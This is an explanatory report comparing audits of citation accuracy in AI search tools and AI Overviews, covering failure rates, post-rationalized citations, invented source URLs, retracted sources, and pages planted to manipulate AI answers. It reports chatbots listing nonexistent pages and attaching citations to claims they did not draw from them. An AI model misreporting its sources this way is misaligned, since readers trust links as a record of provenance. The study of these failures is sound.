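The sample of accepted claims should be larger, because a small error rate there applies to most of the answer. The table shows how the uncertainty in the AI Overviews audit would shrink if more "clear" verdicts were checked. Each row assumes that 5 percent of the checked verdicts were wrong and that every wrong one was a missed failure.

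| "Clear" verdicts checked | Wrong | 95% interval for the error rate | Resulting unsupported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1–25% | 11–32% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6–11% | 12–21% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1–7.6% | 13.6–17.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7–6.5% | 14.2–16.6% |

A reasonable minimum sample is about 400 accepted and 200 rejected claims. With the 12.6 percent rate calculated above, this would give a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Li and colleagues put annotation speed at about 15 examples an hour, for $15 an hour. If two people each label all 600 claims, the work would take about 80 hours in total and cost $1,200, or more if they have to read many long pages to confirm that something is missing.

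A researcher who wants separate rates for health and sports questions, or for two AI tools, needs a sample of this size for each. They also need to repeat the validation when the checker's model or prompt changes, or when they check a new kind of answer.

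## How often citations fail in deployed AI search

Audits of AI search tools have reported failure rates from 11 percent to more than 90 percent. Some of this range comes from real differences between products, but much of it comes from differences in what the auditors counted and which pages they checked it against.

### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Many of the questions were old Google searches. Others came from Reddit, and the researchers submitted some of these as soon as they were posted, before any search engine could index the thread. The most open-ended were essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford.

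Thirty-four crowd workers then read the cited pages and judged every sentence and citation. They also rated how helpful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported their sentence.

| Engine | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Helpfulness (1–5) | Similarity to the cited text (BLEU) |
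|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The 51.5 percent is a plain average of the four engines, and YouChat, which often gave no citations, lowers it. The other three average 65 percent. Support also varied with the type of question. It was 63.4 percent for Google searches that have a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3 percent for All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that when no page answers a question directly, the engine writes statements that no page supports.

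The engine with the most accurate citations was rated least helpful, and the one with the least accurate citations was rated most helpful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and helpfulness. Calculating it from the four pairs of averages in the table gives the same number, so the correlation is across four products rather than thousands of answers. With so few points, an approximate 95 percent interval runs from almost −1 to slightly above 0. The correlation also can't show whether better-cited answers from the same engine seem less helpful.

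Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but the copied sentence may not answer the question. For example, Bing Chat answered a question about society with passages on biological evolution. They measured copying with BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts, by comparing each statement with the sentences that annotators had picked out as evidence for it. The correlation between BLEU and citation precision was 0.80, which again matches the four averages.

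That result depends heavily on Bing Chat, which is far ahead on both measures. Among the other three, perplexity.ai copied least but had the highest precision, by less than a point. Copying is a good explanation for Bing Chat's scores, but results from four engines are weak evidence for a general trade-off between accurate citations and useful answers.

### Finding the original news article

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a widely reported test of whether AI search tools can identify the news article an excerpt came from. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave the excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts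 that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results.

AI search engines failed on about 60 percent of queries in a study covered by Gizmodo's *AI Search Engines Invent Sources for ~60% of Queries, Study Finds*. The headline overstates how often the engines invented sources, because the failures also include answers that got important details wrong. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its queries, getting 28 percent completely right and 57 percent completely wrong, and that Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37 percent.

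This test shows whether a tool can trace a text to its origin, which matters to publishers and to anyone looking for the source of a quotation. It doesn't show whether the pages cited in an answer support its claims. For example, the tools sometimes linked to a syndicated or copied version of an article. Such a link misidentifies the original publisher, but a copy with the same wording supports a claim as well as the original does.

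The test also included publishers that block AI companies' crawlers. A tool that can't read a site should decline to answer, but the tools rarely did. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

### Search modes and research modes

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited nine public systems, four in ordinary search mode and five in research mode, which runs many searches and writes a report. They used 303 questions from an earlier user study. There were 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Browser scripts collected the answers from the products' websites, and GPT-5 checked each statement against every source the system had listed, about 80,000 checks in all.

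| System | Statements per answer | Relevant statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, research mode | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, research mode | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, search mode | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com, research mode | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, "Think Deeper" mode | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
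| Perplexity, research mode | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

In the search modes of You.com, Perplexity and Bing, 23 to 47 percent of relevant statements had no support, and 40 to 68 percent of citations were accurate.

The 97.5 percent for Perplexity is less alarming than it looks because it covers only the statements that GPT-5 judged relevant to the question, about 7 of the 30 in an average report. It is also hard to reconcile with the other columns. Perplexity's reports had roughly six citations each, so 58 percent accuracy means three or four accurate citations per report. But a support rate of 2.5 percent on seven statements means only about one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Most of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that GPT-5 judged irrelevant, so it probably excluded many factual statements along with the introductions and pleasantries.

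The GPT-5 rows are also odd because the unsupported share in both is exactly 100 minus the relevant share. That could happen once by chance, but twice suggests an error in the calculation or the table, so the strong result for GPT-5's research mode needs confirmation. Even so, the ordinary search modes failed often enough that the audit's overall finding doesn't depend on its most extreme rows.

About 15 percent of the URLs returned an error, usually because of a paywall or a missing page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded those sources, which may inflate the unsupported share.

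### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

The AI startup Oumi analyzed AI Overviews for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* puts the number of searches at 4,326. Oumi ran two rounds, which Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates to October and February. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the rounds, and the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 percent.

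The citations got worse over the same period. The "ungrounded" share of correct answers rose from 37 to 56 percent, The Decoder reports. The newspaper's article, carried by the Miami Herald, defines an ungrounded answer as one that links to websites that don't completely support its information. Multiplying the figures shows that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 to 40 percent.

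Google disputes the analysis. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said that it "has serious holes" and doesn't reflect what people search for, according to Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study*. Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* notes that Google also pointed to problems with the benchmark. The objection about what people search for is reasonable, since one of the questions that an overview got wrong was about the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, and few searches are like that. But an unusual set of questions doesn't explain why support fell between two rounds on the same benchmark. Mistakes in the benchmark's answers would change which overviews count as correct, but have little to do with whether a link supports a statement.

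The best-known number from the analysis, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, is also the weakest. The Miami Herald's text bases it on 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Only 13.7 percent of searches did in the audit by Xu and colleagues, and at that rate the same calculation gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

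Xu and colleagues collected their overviews in March and April 2026, shortly after the second Oumi round. Their searches came from Google's lists of trending topics, and roughly half were about sports. An overview appeared for 64.7 percent of searches worded as questions but only 9.5 percent of the rest.

Their program checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews and found no support for 11.0 percent of them. No cited page addressed 7.0 percent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the cited pages disagreed on 1.4 percent. The unsupported share could be as low as 5.3 percent because the program skipped social media and video pages.

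The supported share was highest for health, at 94.8 percent, with politics close behind. Without questions about fast-changing facts, such as school closings, the share was between 86 and 95 percent for 18 of the 19 topics.

### Why 11 percent and 50 percent can both be right

Xu and colleagues found that 11 percent of claims were unsupported, while Oumi found that about half of all overviews contained unsupported facts. These results for the same product don't necessarily conflict, because an answer with 13 claims counts toward Oumi's figure if any one of them is unsupported.

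If each claim had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 78 percent of overviews with 13 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹³). The actual share is lower because unsupported claims cluster in the same overviews. In the data of Xu and colleagues, 41.9 percent of overviews had support for every claim, so 58.1 percent had at least one failure. That is close to Oumi's 56 percent, although the questions were different and Oumi's figure covers only correct answers.

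Most of the overviews that failed had only one or two faults. The median overview had support for 93 percent of its claims, and only 205 of the 7,491 had support for fewer than half. The 11 percent figure is therefore more useful to a reader deciding how far to trust one sentence, while the 58 percent figure applies to someone who copies the whole overview into a report.

Other published figures have the same problem. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, which found that sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 percent of statements. That range would mean something quite different if it were a percentage of whole answers.

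### More research and weaker citations

Onweller and colleagues found that letting a model search more can make its citations worse. They tested 14 models as research agents that could run searches and open pages before writing a report, using questions from two existing benchmarks. The models ran in software the researchers had built, so the companies' own products may behave differently.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked, and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. That figure was 24 to 51 percent for the three open-weight models.

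Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 11 models. GPT-5 Mini scored lowest and produced the most citations (1,272). Onweller and colleagues see a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy.

They then varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page requests) for two of the models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the facts | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the facts |
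|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarize this as a drop of about 42 percent, but the figure is in percentage points. It averages a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the drop came early. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, and Claude barely changed after 50. At every depth, more than 92 percent of the links worked and led to relevant pages, so the models were still finding suitable sources.

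Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with many passages to combine is more likely to mix up facts from different sources. Their scoring rule could also explain the drop, because it checks one page at a time and so penalizes sentences that combine facts from several pages. A model that has read more pages probably writes more of these sentences. Checking each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the drop remains.

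The sample may also be small. The percentages for Claude at 10 calls could come from a total of 39 citations, or a multiple of 39. In the main experiment, the share of questions on which a model produced valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model but not the 130 the paper describes. GPT-5.4 also scored 47.7 percent in that experiment, better than in any of the deeper settings in the table, although the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls in the main experiment.

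In the comparison by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, Perplexity's research mode left far more relevant statements unsupported than its search mode, while GPT-5's research mode did much better than its search mode, if those figures are sound. Long research probably makes accurate citation harder, but the size of the effect depends on the model and perhaps on the scoring rule.

### Sources that chatbots list on request

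In Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), the group Just Facts describes a test that it published in August 2026. It gave the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude a spreadsheet of 100 multiple-choice questions about politically disputed facts, and told them to list the addresses of the sources they had used. The chatbots got 326 of the 400 answers right. They listed 419 sources, which Just Facts sorted as follows:

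| Result | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The page exists and backs the answer | 192 | 46% |
| The page doesn't exist | 104 | 25% |
| The page doesn't answer the question | 77 | 18% |
| The page is about something else | 18 | 4% |
| The page contradicts the answer | 15 | 4% |
| Just Facts considers the page false | 13 | 3% |

The last row doesn't belong in a measure of support, since a page can support a claim even if its content is false. If those 13 pages support the answers they were listed for, the supporting share is 49 percent, or 65 percent among pages that exist.

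Just Facts found no trace of 86 of the missing pages in the Internet Archive or on Google. These made up 21 percent of all the links, well above the 3 to 13 percent of invented addresses that Rao and colleagues found. The task may explain the difference. A search tool normally links to pages it has just retrieved, but a chatbot that has to fill in a table of 100 sources may write some of the addresses from memory.

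The scores were 57 percent for ChatGPT, 49 for Gemini, 44 for Claude and 32 for Grok. With only about 100 links for each chatbot, the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

Just Facts wrote the questions, decided which answers were right and judged the sources. Many of the questions were already on its website, and some of the chatbots cited that site. It did publish its analysis plan, the questions and the replies, so others can check its judgments. We can learn little from the test about the links that appear beside sentences in ordinary AI search answers.

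### Comparing the audits

The Harrow Bridge answer has a failure rate of 40 to 80 percent, depending on the counting rule, and it fails when counted as a whole. The table lists what each audit counted.

| Audit | Systems | What it counted | Judge | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 4 search engines | Sentences, against their own citations | Crowd workers | 48.5% |
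| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 4 search engines | Citations | Crowd workers | 25.5% |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 2025 | 8 search tools | Attempts to identify a news article | Tow Center | About 60% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2025 | 9 search and research modes | Relevant statements, against all listed sources | GPT-5 | 12.5–97.5% |
| Oumi, second round | Google AI Overviews | Whole answers, correct ones only | Oumi | 56% |
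| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Atomic claims, against all cited pages | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | Google AI Overviews | Whole answers | Grok 4.1 Fast | 58.1% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | 14 models as research agents | Pairs of one sentence and one page | Language model | 23–76% |
| Issues & Insights, 2026 | 4 chatbots | Links listed on request | Just Facts | 54% |

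Except for the news test, these audits all check in some form whether a page supports a statement. Other studies of AI citations measure different things. For example, Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, scored 1,517 references from nine systems on qualities such as currency and authority, so their results aren't comparable with those of the audits.

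The rows also differ in their checkers, whose mistakes could move some of the figures by several points.

### Whether citations have improved

Liu and colleagues found 48.5 percent of sentences unsupported in 2023, and Xu and colleagues found 11.0 percent of individual facts unsupported in 2026. Very little of that difference can safely be called progress, because the second audit was much more lenient. It accepted support from any page the overview cited, while the first checked each sentence against its own links.

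The questions also differ. Three of the four engines in 2023 answered almost everything, including the All Souls essay questions, whereas Google aims to show an overview only when it has high confidence in the quality of the answer.

The Next Web disagrees, claiming that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", but its evidence comes from other tests. One of these measured whether answers are correct, and found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news more often in 2025 than a year earlier. None of these audits gave the Tow Center's excerpts to newer tools.

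Only two of the audits let us compare systems with everything else held roughly constant. Oumi found that after Google changed models, more answers were correct but support was weaker. Onweller and colleagues tested consecutive versions of several models. Scores fell from 77 to 54 percent between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and from 59 to 48 percent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but rose from 52 to 59 percent between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. If each model answered only about 30 questions, some of these changes may be noise, but they are still a good reason not to assume a newer model cites more accurately.

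A direct test would put the 2023 questions to current engines and apply the same rules. The annotators needed about four minutes per answer, so checking four engines would take just under 400 hours. The newer engines would have an unfair advantage, because people have had more than three years to post searchable answers to the Reddit questions that were new in 2023.

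## Answers that pass the check and still mislead

A search tool whose citations always passed the check could still give bad answers. The first sentence of the Harrow Bridge answer is fully supported but false, because page 1 has the wrong year. A support check doesn't cover whether the page is reliable, why somebody published it, whether the model used it, or what the answer leaves out.

### Wrong and weak sources

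The most direct evidence on how source quality, support and accuracy relate comes from medicine. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. For each one, physicians wrote criteria that add or subtract points. An answer might gain points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose points for recommending a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions, and the researchers measured three things about the overviews:

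| Property | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | A program scored each page on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it disclosed conflicts of interest | Cited pages scored slightly below Google's top five ordinary results on four of the six |
| Support | HallOumi, an open-source classifier, compared statements with their cited pages | 47.1 percent of the checkable statements had support, or an estimated 56.7 percent after correcting for the classifier's errors |
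| Accuracy and completeness | GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the physicians' criteria | 39.3 percent of the available points |

How well an overview's statements were supported had almost no correlation (0.01) with how many of the physicians' points it earned. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4 percent, compared with 39.2 percent for those with citations. Source quality was also only weakly correlated with the physicians' points, at 0.10 under one set of quality criteria and −0.05 under the other.

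Measurement error may partly explain the weak correlation. An overview with citations had only about four checkable statements on average, and HallOumi disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, usually by rejecting one they accepted. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is, but they are unlikely to hide a strong one. When the researchers repeated the analysis on short questions only, the correlation was still just 0.06.

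In their audit of AI Overviews on trending topics, Xu and colleagues also describe source credibility and claim support as "largely independent". They rated websites from 0 to 1 using a score that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Their averages by topic are consistent with a weak link, since the five topics with the highest support all cited sources of above-average credibility. But topics differ in many other ways, and the ratings covered only 60 percent of the citations. If the two properties are independent, directing a model to more credible websites won't make it report them more accurately.

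The two studies seem to disagree about whether overviews cite better pages than ordinary search returns, but where they overlap, the difference is small and favors ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found an average credibility of 0.73 for cited pages and 0.61 for the whole first page of results. When they counted only the first five results, as Agnoli and colleagues did, ordinary search was slightly ahead. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a comparison covering 14,212 queries, reports that AI search moves attention away from popular and institutional websites, and warns that overviews may rely on low-credibility sources for high-stakes questions.

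A source may also have been written by another language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could read 19,154 of the 26,266 pages these engines cited. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged about 16 percent of the pages they could read. Copilot had the highest share of flagged pages, at 27.8 percent, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 7.3 percent. The shares for individual engines are probably too low, because Allaham and Diakopoulos divided by all the pages each engine cited, including those they couldn't read.

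The 16 percent may be too low as well. Pangram missed about 31 percent of a sample of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, assuming AI wrote all of the articles.

An AI-written page can be accurate, but the agreement a support checker finds between an answer and its source is weaker evidence when language models wrote both, because they may repeat the same mistake. A later AI answer could even cite a page based on an earlier one. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes an "AI-fueled feedback loop" involving a real company's fictional website, which made him think he had missed something major in his reporting for ProPublica. The phone numbers listed online for this supposed multinational oil storage company were the same as those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office.

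Retracted research is a clearer case, because the publisher has formally withdrawn the paper, but a sentence that accurately reports its findings still passes the support test. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools about 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and then a summary of the paper, and finally asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made specifically for research did not get all five right for any paper. Each tool included between 2 and 8 of the retracted papers in its overviews or lists without a warning.

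A tool can also avoid retracted papers by failing to find them. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested AI tools with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in 1. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low number doesn't show that it was more careful.

A program can catch many retractions by looking up each cited paper in the Retraction Watch database. Other errors in sources are harder to catch, but a checker can search for the claim on pages the answer doesn't cite and report any disagreement, even if it can't tell which page is right.

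### Missing evidence

Suppose a truck driver asks whether a 30-tonne truck can cross the Harrow Bridge. The search tool answers in three sentences:

| Sentence in the answer | What the cited page contains | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Engineers designed the bridge for trucks of up to 40 tonnes." | The original design limit | |
| "A 2025 inspection found its main cables in good condition." | The inspectors' full report | The inspectors also found cracks in the deck and set a temporary limit of 7.5 tonnes. |
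| "It is open in both directions." | A current traffic notice | |

Citation recall and precision are both 100 percent. Every sentence is true, so checking the facts one by one wouldn't reveal the problem. The driver would still reach the wrong conclusion because the answer leaves out a sentence from one of the pages it cites.

To catch this, a checker has to work in the other direction, from the sources to the answer:

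1. It collects every page the tool retrieved, whether or not the answer cites it.
2. It lists the facts on those pages that bear on the question.
3. It marks the facts that the answer leaves out.
4. For each one, it asks whether a reader who knew it would answer the question differently.

The fourth step is necessary because any short answer leaves out most of what its sources contain. The truck driver needs to know the bridge's weight limit but not its length. People will disagree about less obvious cases, so this check will probably be less consistent than a support check. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' score for one-sided answers is a simple version of the same idea, but it applies only to debate questions.

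The check also can't find evidence that the tool never retrieved. To catch such omissions, someone has to write down beforehand what a good answer should contain, as the HealthBench physicians did. Agnoli and colleagues found that missing content accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and errors for 11 percent. The overviews earned 21.6 percent of the points for completeness. That score is somewhat harsh, because the physicians' criteria were meant for slightly longer answers than Google's overviews, which averaged 283 words. A missing detail also doesn't always mislead the reader.

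Checking against specific criteria also caught errors that a general check missed. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as the claim that a patient should have blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews on those questions, 22.2 percent contained such a claim. Among overviews that had passed a general check for factual errors, 28 percent did.

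### Citations added after the fact

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. A support checker tests only the second condition. When a model answers from memory and then finds a page that agrees, the citation fails the third condition. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

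They propose two tests. The first is to change the relevant fact in the cited document. If page 1 now dated the Harrow Bridge to 1937 and the model still answered 1931 with a link to page 1, the date must have come from somewhere else. The second is to add irrelevant material, which shouldn't move a faithful citation. Their experiment used the second test on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

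1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and attached citations to individual phrases.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage came from an unrelated search, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the answers in which the original phrase appeared again, between 63 and 70 percent of the total.

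Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and added a control: they ran the model with and without the copied words and subtracted the second citation rate from the first. For relevant but uncited passages, the effect was 9 to 15 percent on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 2.9 percent on a set that used other web pages. The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave a rate of 79 to 90 percent, but the model had cited all of those passages before the change. When they counted only citations attached to the copied claim, the effect was 11 to 20 percent.

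Khan and Bhuyan's results are much lower than the 57 percent for Command R+, partly because they included answers in which the copied words didn't reappear. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, their figure would have been as low as 36 to 40 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and prompts. Because the rate depends on the setup, we can't use either figure to estimate how often commercial search tools do this.

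There is also disagreement about what the experiment measures. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the copied words, so a model that cites it may be following its instruction to answer from the passages. A support checker would also catch many of these citations. For example, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon with four words about Heath Ledger added at the end doesn't support a claim about who played the Joker in a film. The experiment shows that word matching can attract a citation, but it gives only indirect evidence about citations that a support checker can't catch, where the page fully supports the claim but the model never used it.

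*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) identifies the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, that determine whether it adds a citation. The study used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts affect the output. The components relied heavily on simple cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the answer and the passage. Larger models may work differently.

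Unfaithful citations could also explain why support and accuracy were unrelated in Google's medical overviews. Gemini may have written much of the advice from its training data and then found pages to match. To confirm this, Agnoli and colleagues would need to compare the overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without search.

Faithfulness matters little to a reader checking a single claim, but it matters more to one who treats the links as a record of research. A model may have reached its conclusion before reading any of the eight pages it links to, even though all eight look like sources for that conclusion. Outdated information can also pass the check when a model repeats something from its training data and links to an old page that agrees. Faithfulness matters to developers too, because removing a bad page from the index won't correct an answer that came from the model's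 memory.

### Pages written to be cited

Companies have long adjusted their web pages to rank higher in search results. Adjusting them to appear in AI answers is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Much of it is harmless, such as adding statistics and references to a page. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) points out that honest and dishonest GEO use the same techniques and differ only in intent, so they are hard to tell apart from the text.

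In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easy the dishonest kind can be.

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist, according to his account reposted on SoylentNews. Within 24 hours, leading AI systems were citing the article as fact, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews all repeated the claim. Google told Germain that its ranking systems keep search results 99 percent free of spam. After the story, Google updated its spam policy to ban attempts to manipulate AI answers, but researchers still managed similar tricks, according to 24 Kanal's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*.

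Few people had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so the false article had almost no competition, which seems to matter. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no such effect.

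Paid promotion can reach more competitive subjects. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on sites where anyone can post. Across nine American and Chinese AI search engines, the network accounted for 4.5 to 20 percent of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. On eight of the engines, its clients appeared in 52 percent of answers, compared with 68 percent for the leading companies in each category. The 52 percent figure doesn't show how many of those clients the engines would have named without the promotion.

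A support checker would pass Germain's ranking, because his article states that he came first. Counting sources doesn't help much if they share an author. Suppose the odds of a claim being true start at 1:1, and each independent page supporting it triples them. Five pages raise the odds to 243:1. But if one promoter would have published the same five pages whether or not the claim was true, they provide no evidence, and the odds should stay at 1:1.

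A useful check determines whether anyone unconnected with the subject confirms the claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, recommends comparing independent sources and looking for conflicts of interest. Tang and colleagues found that defenses against coordinated posts need information about the accounts and platforms involved as well as the text. The survey warns that strict filters may penalize small publishers who describe their own products honestly, while loose filters favor anyone who can publish in bulk.

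### Whether a citation should promise truth

Researchers who treat attribution as separate from truth have good reasons. Checking support requires only the claim and the page, while checking truth also requires judging which sources are reliable. Combining the two would make failures harder to diagnose. In the hot-dog case, the model reported the article accurately. Its mistake was choosing that article as a source, so teaching it to quote more carefully would not fix the problem. The citation was still useful because it led readers to the page where the false claim started. Wallat and colleagues would count the false claim as an error in the answer, not in the citation.

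The opposing argument is based on how readers treat citations. People rarely open the links, and citations make them trust AI answers more, according to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite. These readers take a link as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. Khan and Bhuyan call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". Provenance is a weaker guarantee than truth, but current systems don't reliably provide it either.

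Attribution should still be measured separately, but that doesn't excuse the company that publishes the answer. Its system selected the pages and what to leave out, and the reader can't see the alternatives. The company could accurately tell the truck driver that every sentence had a sound citation, but that wouldn't justify the answer. Labeling a sentence "verified" because it passed a support check overstates what was checked. An accurate label would be "The linked page contains this claim."

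## Whether citations help readers catch wrong answers

A label such as "The linked page contains this claim" helps only readers who open the page. Citations could help those readers find a mistake, but they could also make other readers more likely to believe a wrong answer. Researchers have tested both possibilities on people who read one answer at a time, rather than comparing two as raters do. Some of these experiments measured trust, and others measured overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer.

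### How links affect trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own into a web page. (This is a different team from the Ding and colleagues who compared automatic checkers.) ChatGPT answered each question, and the program cut long answers to three sentences. Each participant got answers with no citations, one, or five. Citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and moving the mouse over a number showed the web address.

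The program found the citations by searching Google for the text of the finished answer, so ChatGPT hadn't used the cited pages. Some participants instead got random citations, which were addresses taken from other people's questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1–10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

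People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.1 points (0.39 − 0.27) compared with no citations, which is too little to distinguish from zero with groups of this size. These estimates don't establish the paper's conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random.

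It's also unclear why random citations scored lower. A bracketed number looks the same whether or not its link is relevant, and participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8 percent). Answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. If trust fell only in the checked answers, the overall average would drop by about 0.06 points, a fifth of the reported 0.27.

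The rest could be chance, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the true margins of error would be almost twice as wide. The difference between valid and random citations would then not be statistically significant, though the difference between valid citations and none still would be.

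The low rating for checked answers doesn't show that checking reduces trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, as Ding and colleagues predicted. They didn't record whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell how much of the added trust was misplaced.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each participant read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group saw the answers with links, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased each answer seemed, and Li and Aral combined these ratings into a trust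 score from 1 to 7.

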